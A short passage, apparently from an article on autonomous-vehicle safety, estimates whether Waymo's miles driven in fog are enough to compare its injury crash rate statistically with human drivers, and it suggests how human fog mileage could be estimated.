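Such data could soon be useful for injury crashes, though not for deaths. Suppose 1 per cent of Waymo's 82.4 million Bay Area miles, or 824,000 miles, were in fog. At Waymo's San Francisco benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 5.5 over that distance. If Waymo had none, the upper 95 per cent bound on its rate would be about 3.6 per million miles, well below the benchmark.

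Waymo may therefore already have driven far enough in fog for a meaningful comparison of its injury rate with that of human drivers. The human rate would be harder to calculate because nobody routinely records how many miles people drive in fog. Researchers could estimate that mileage by combining hourly traffic counts with local visibility measurements, then count the police-reported crashes on the same roads during the same hours.
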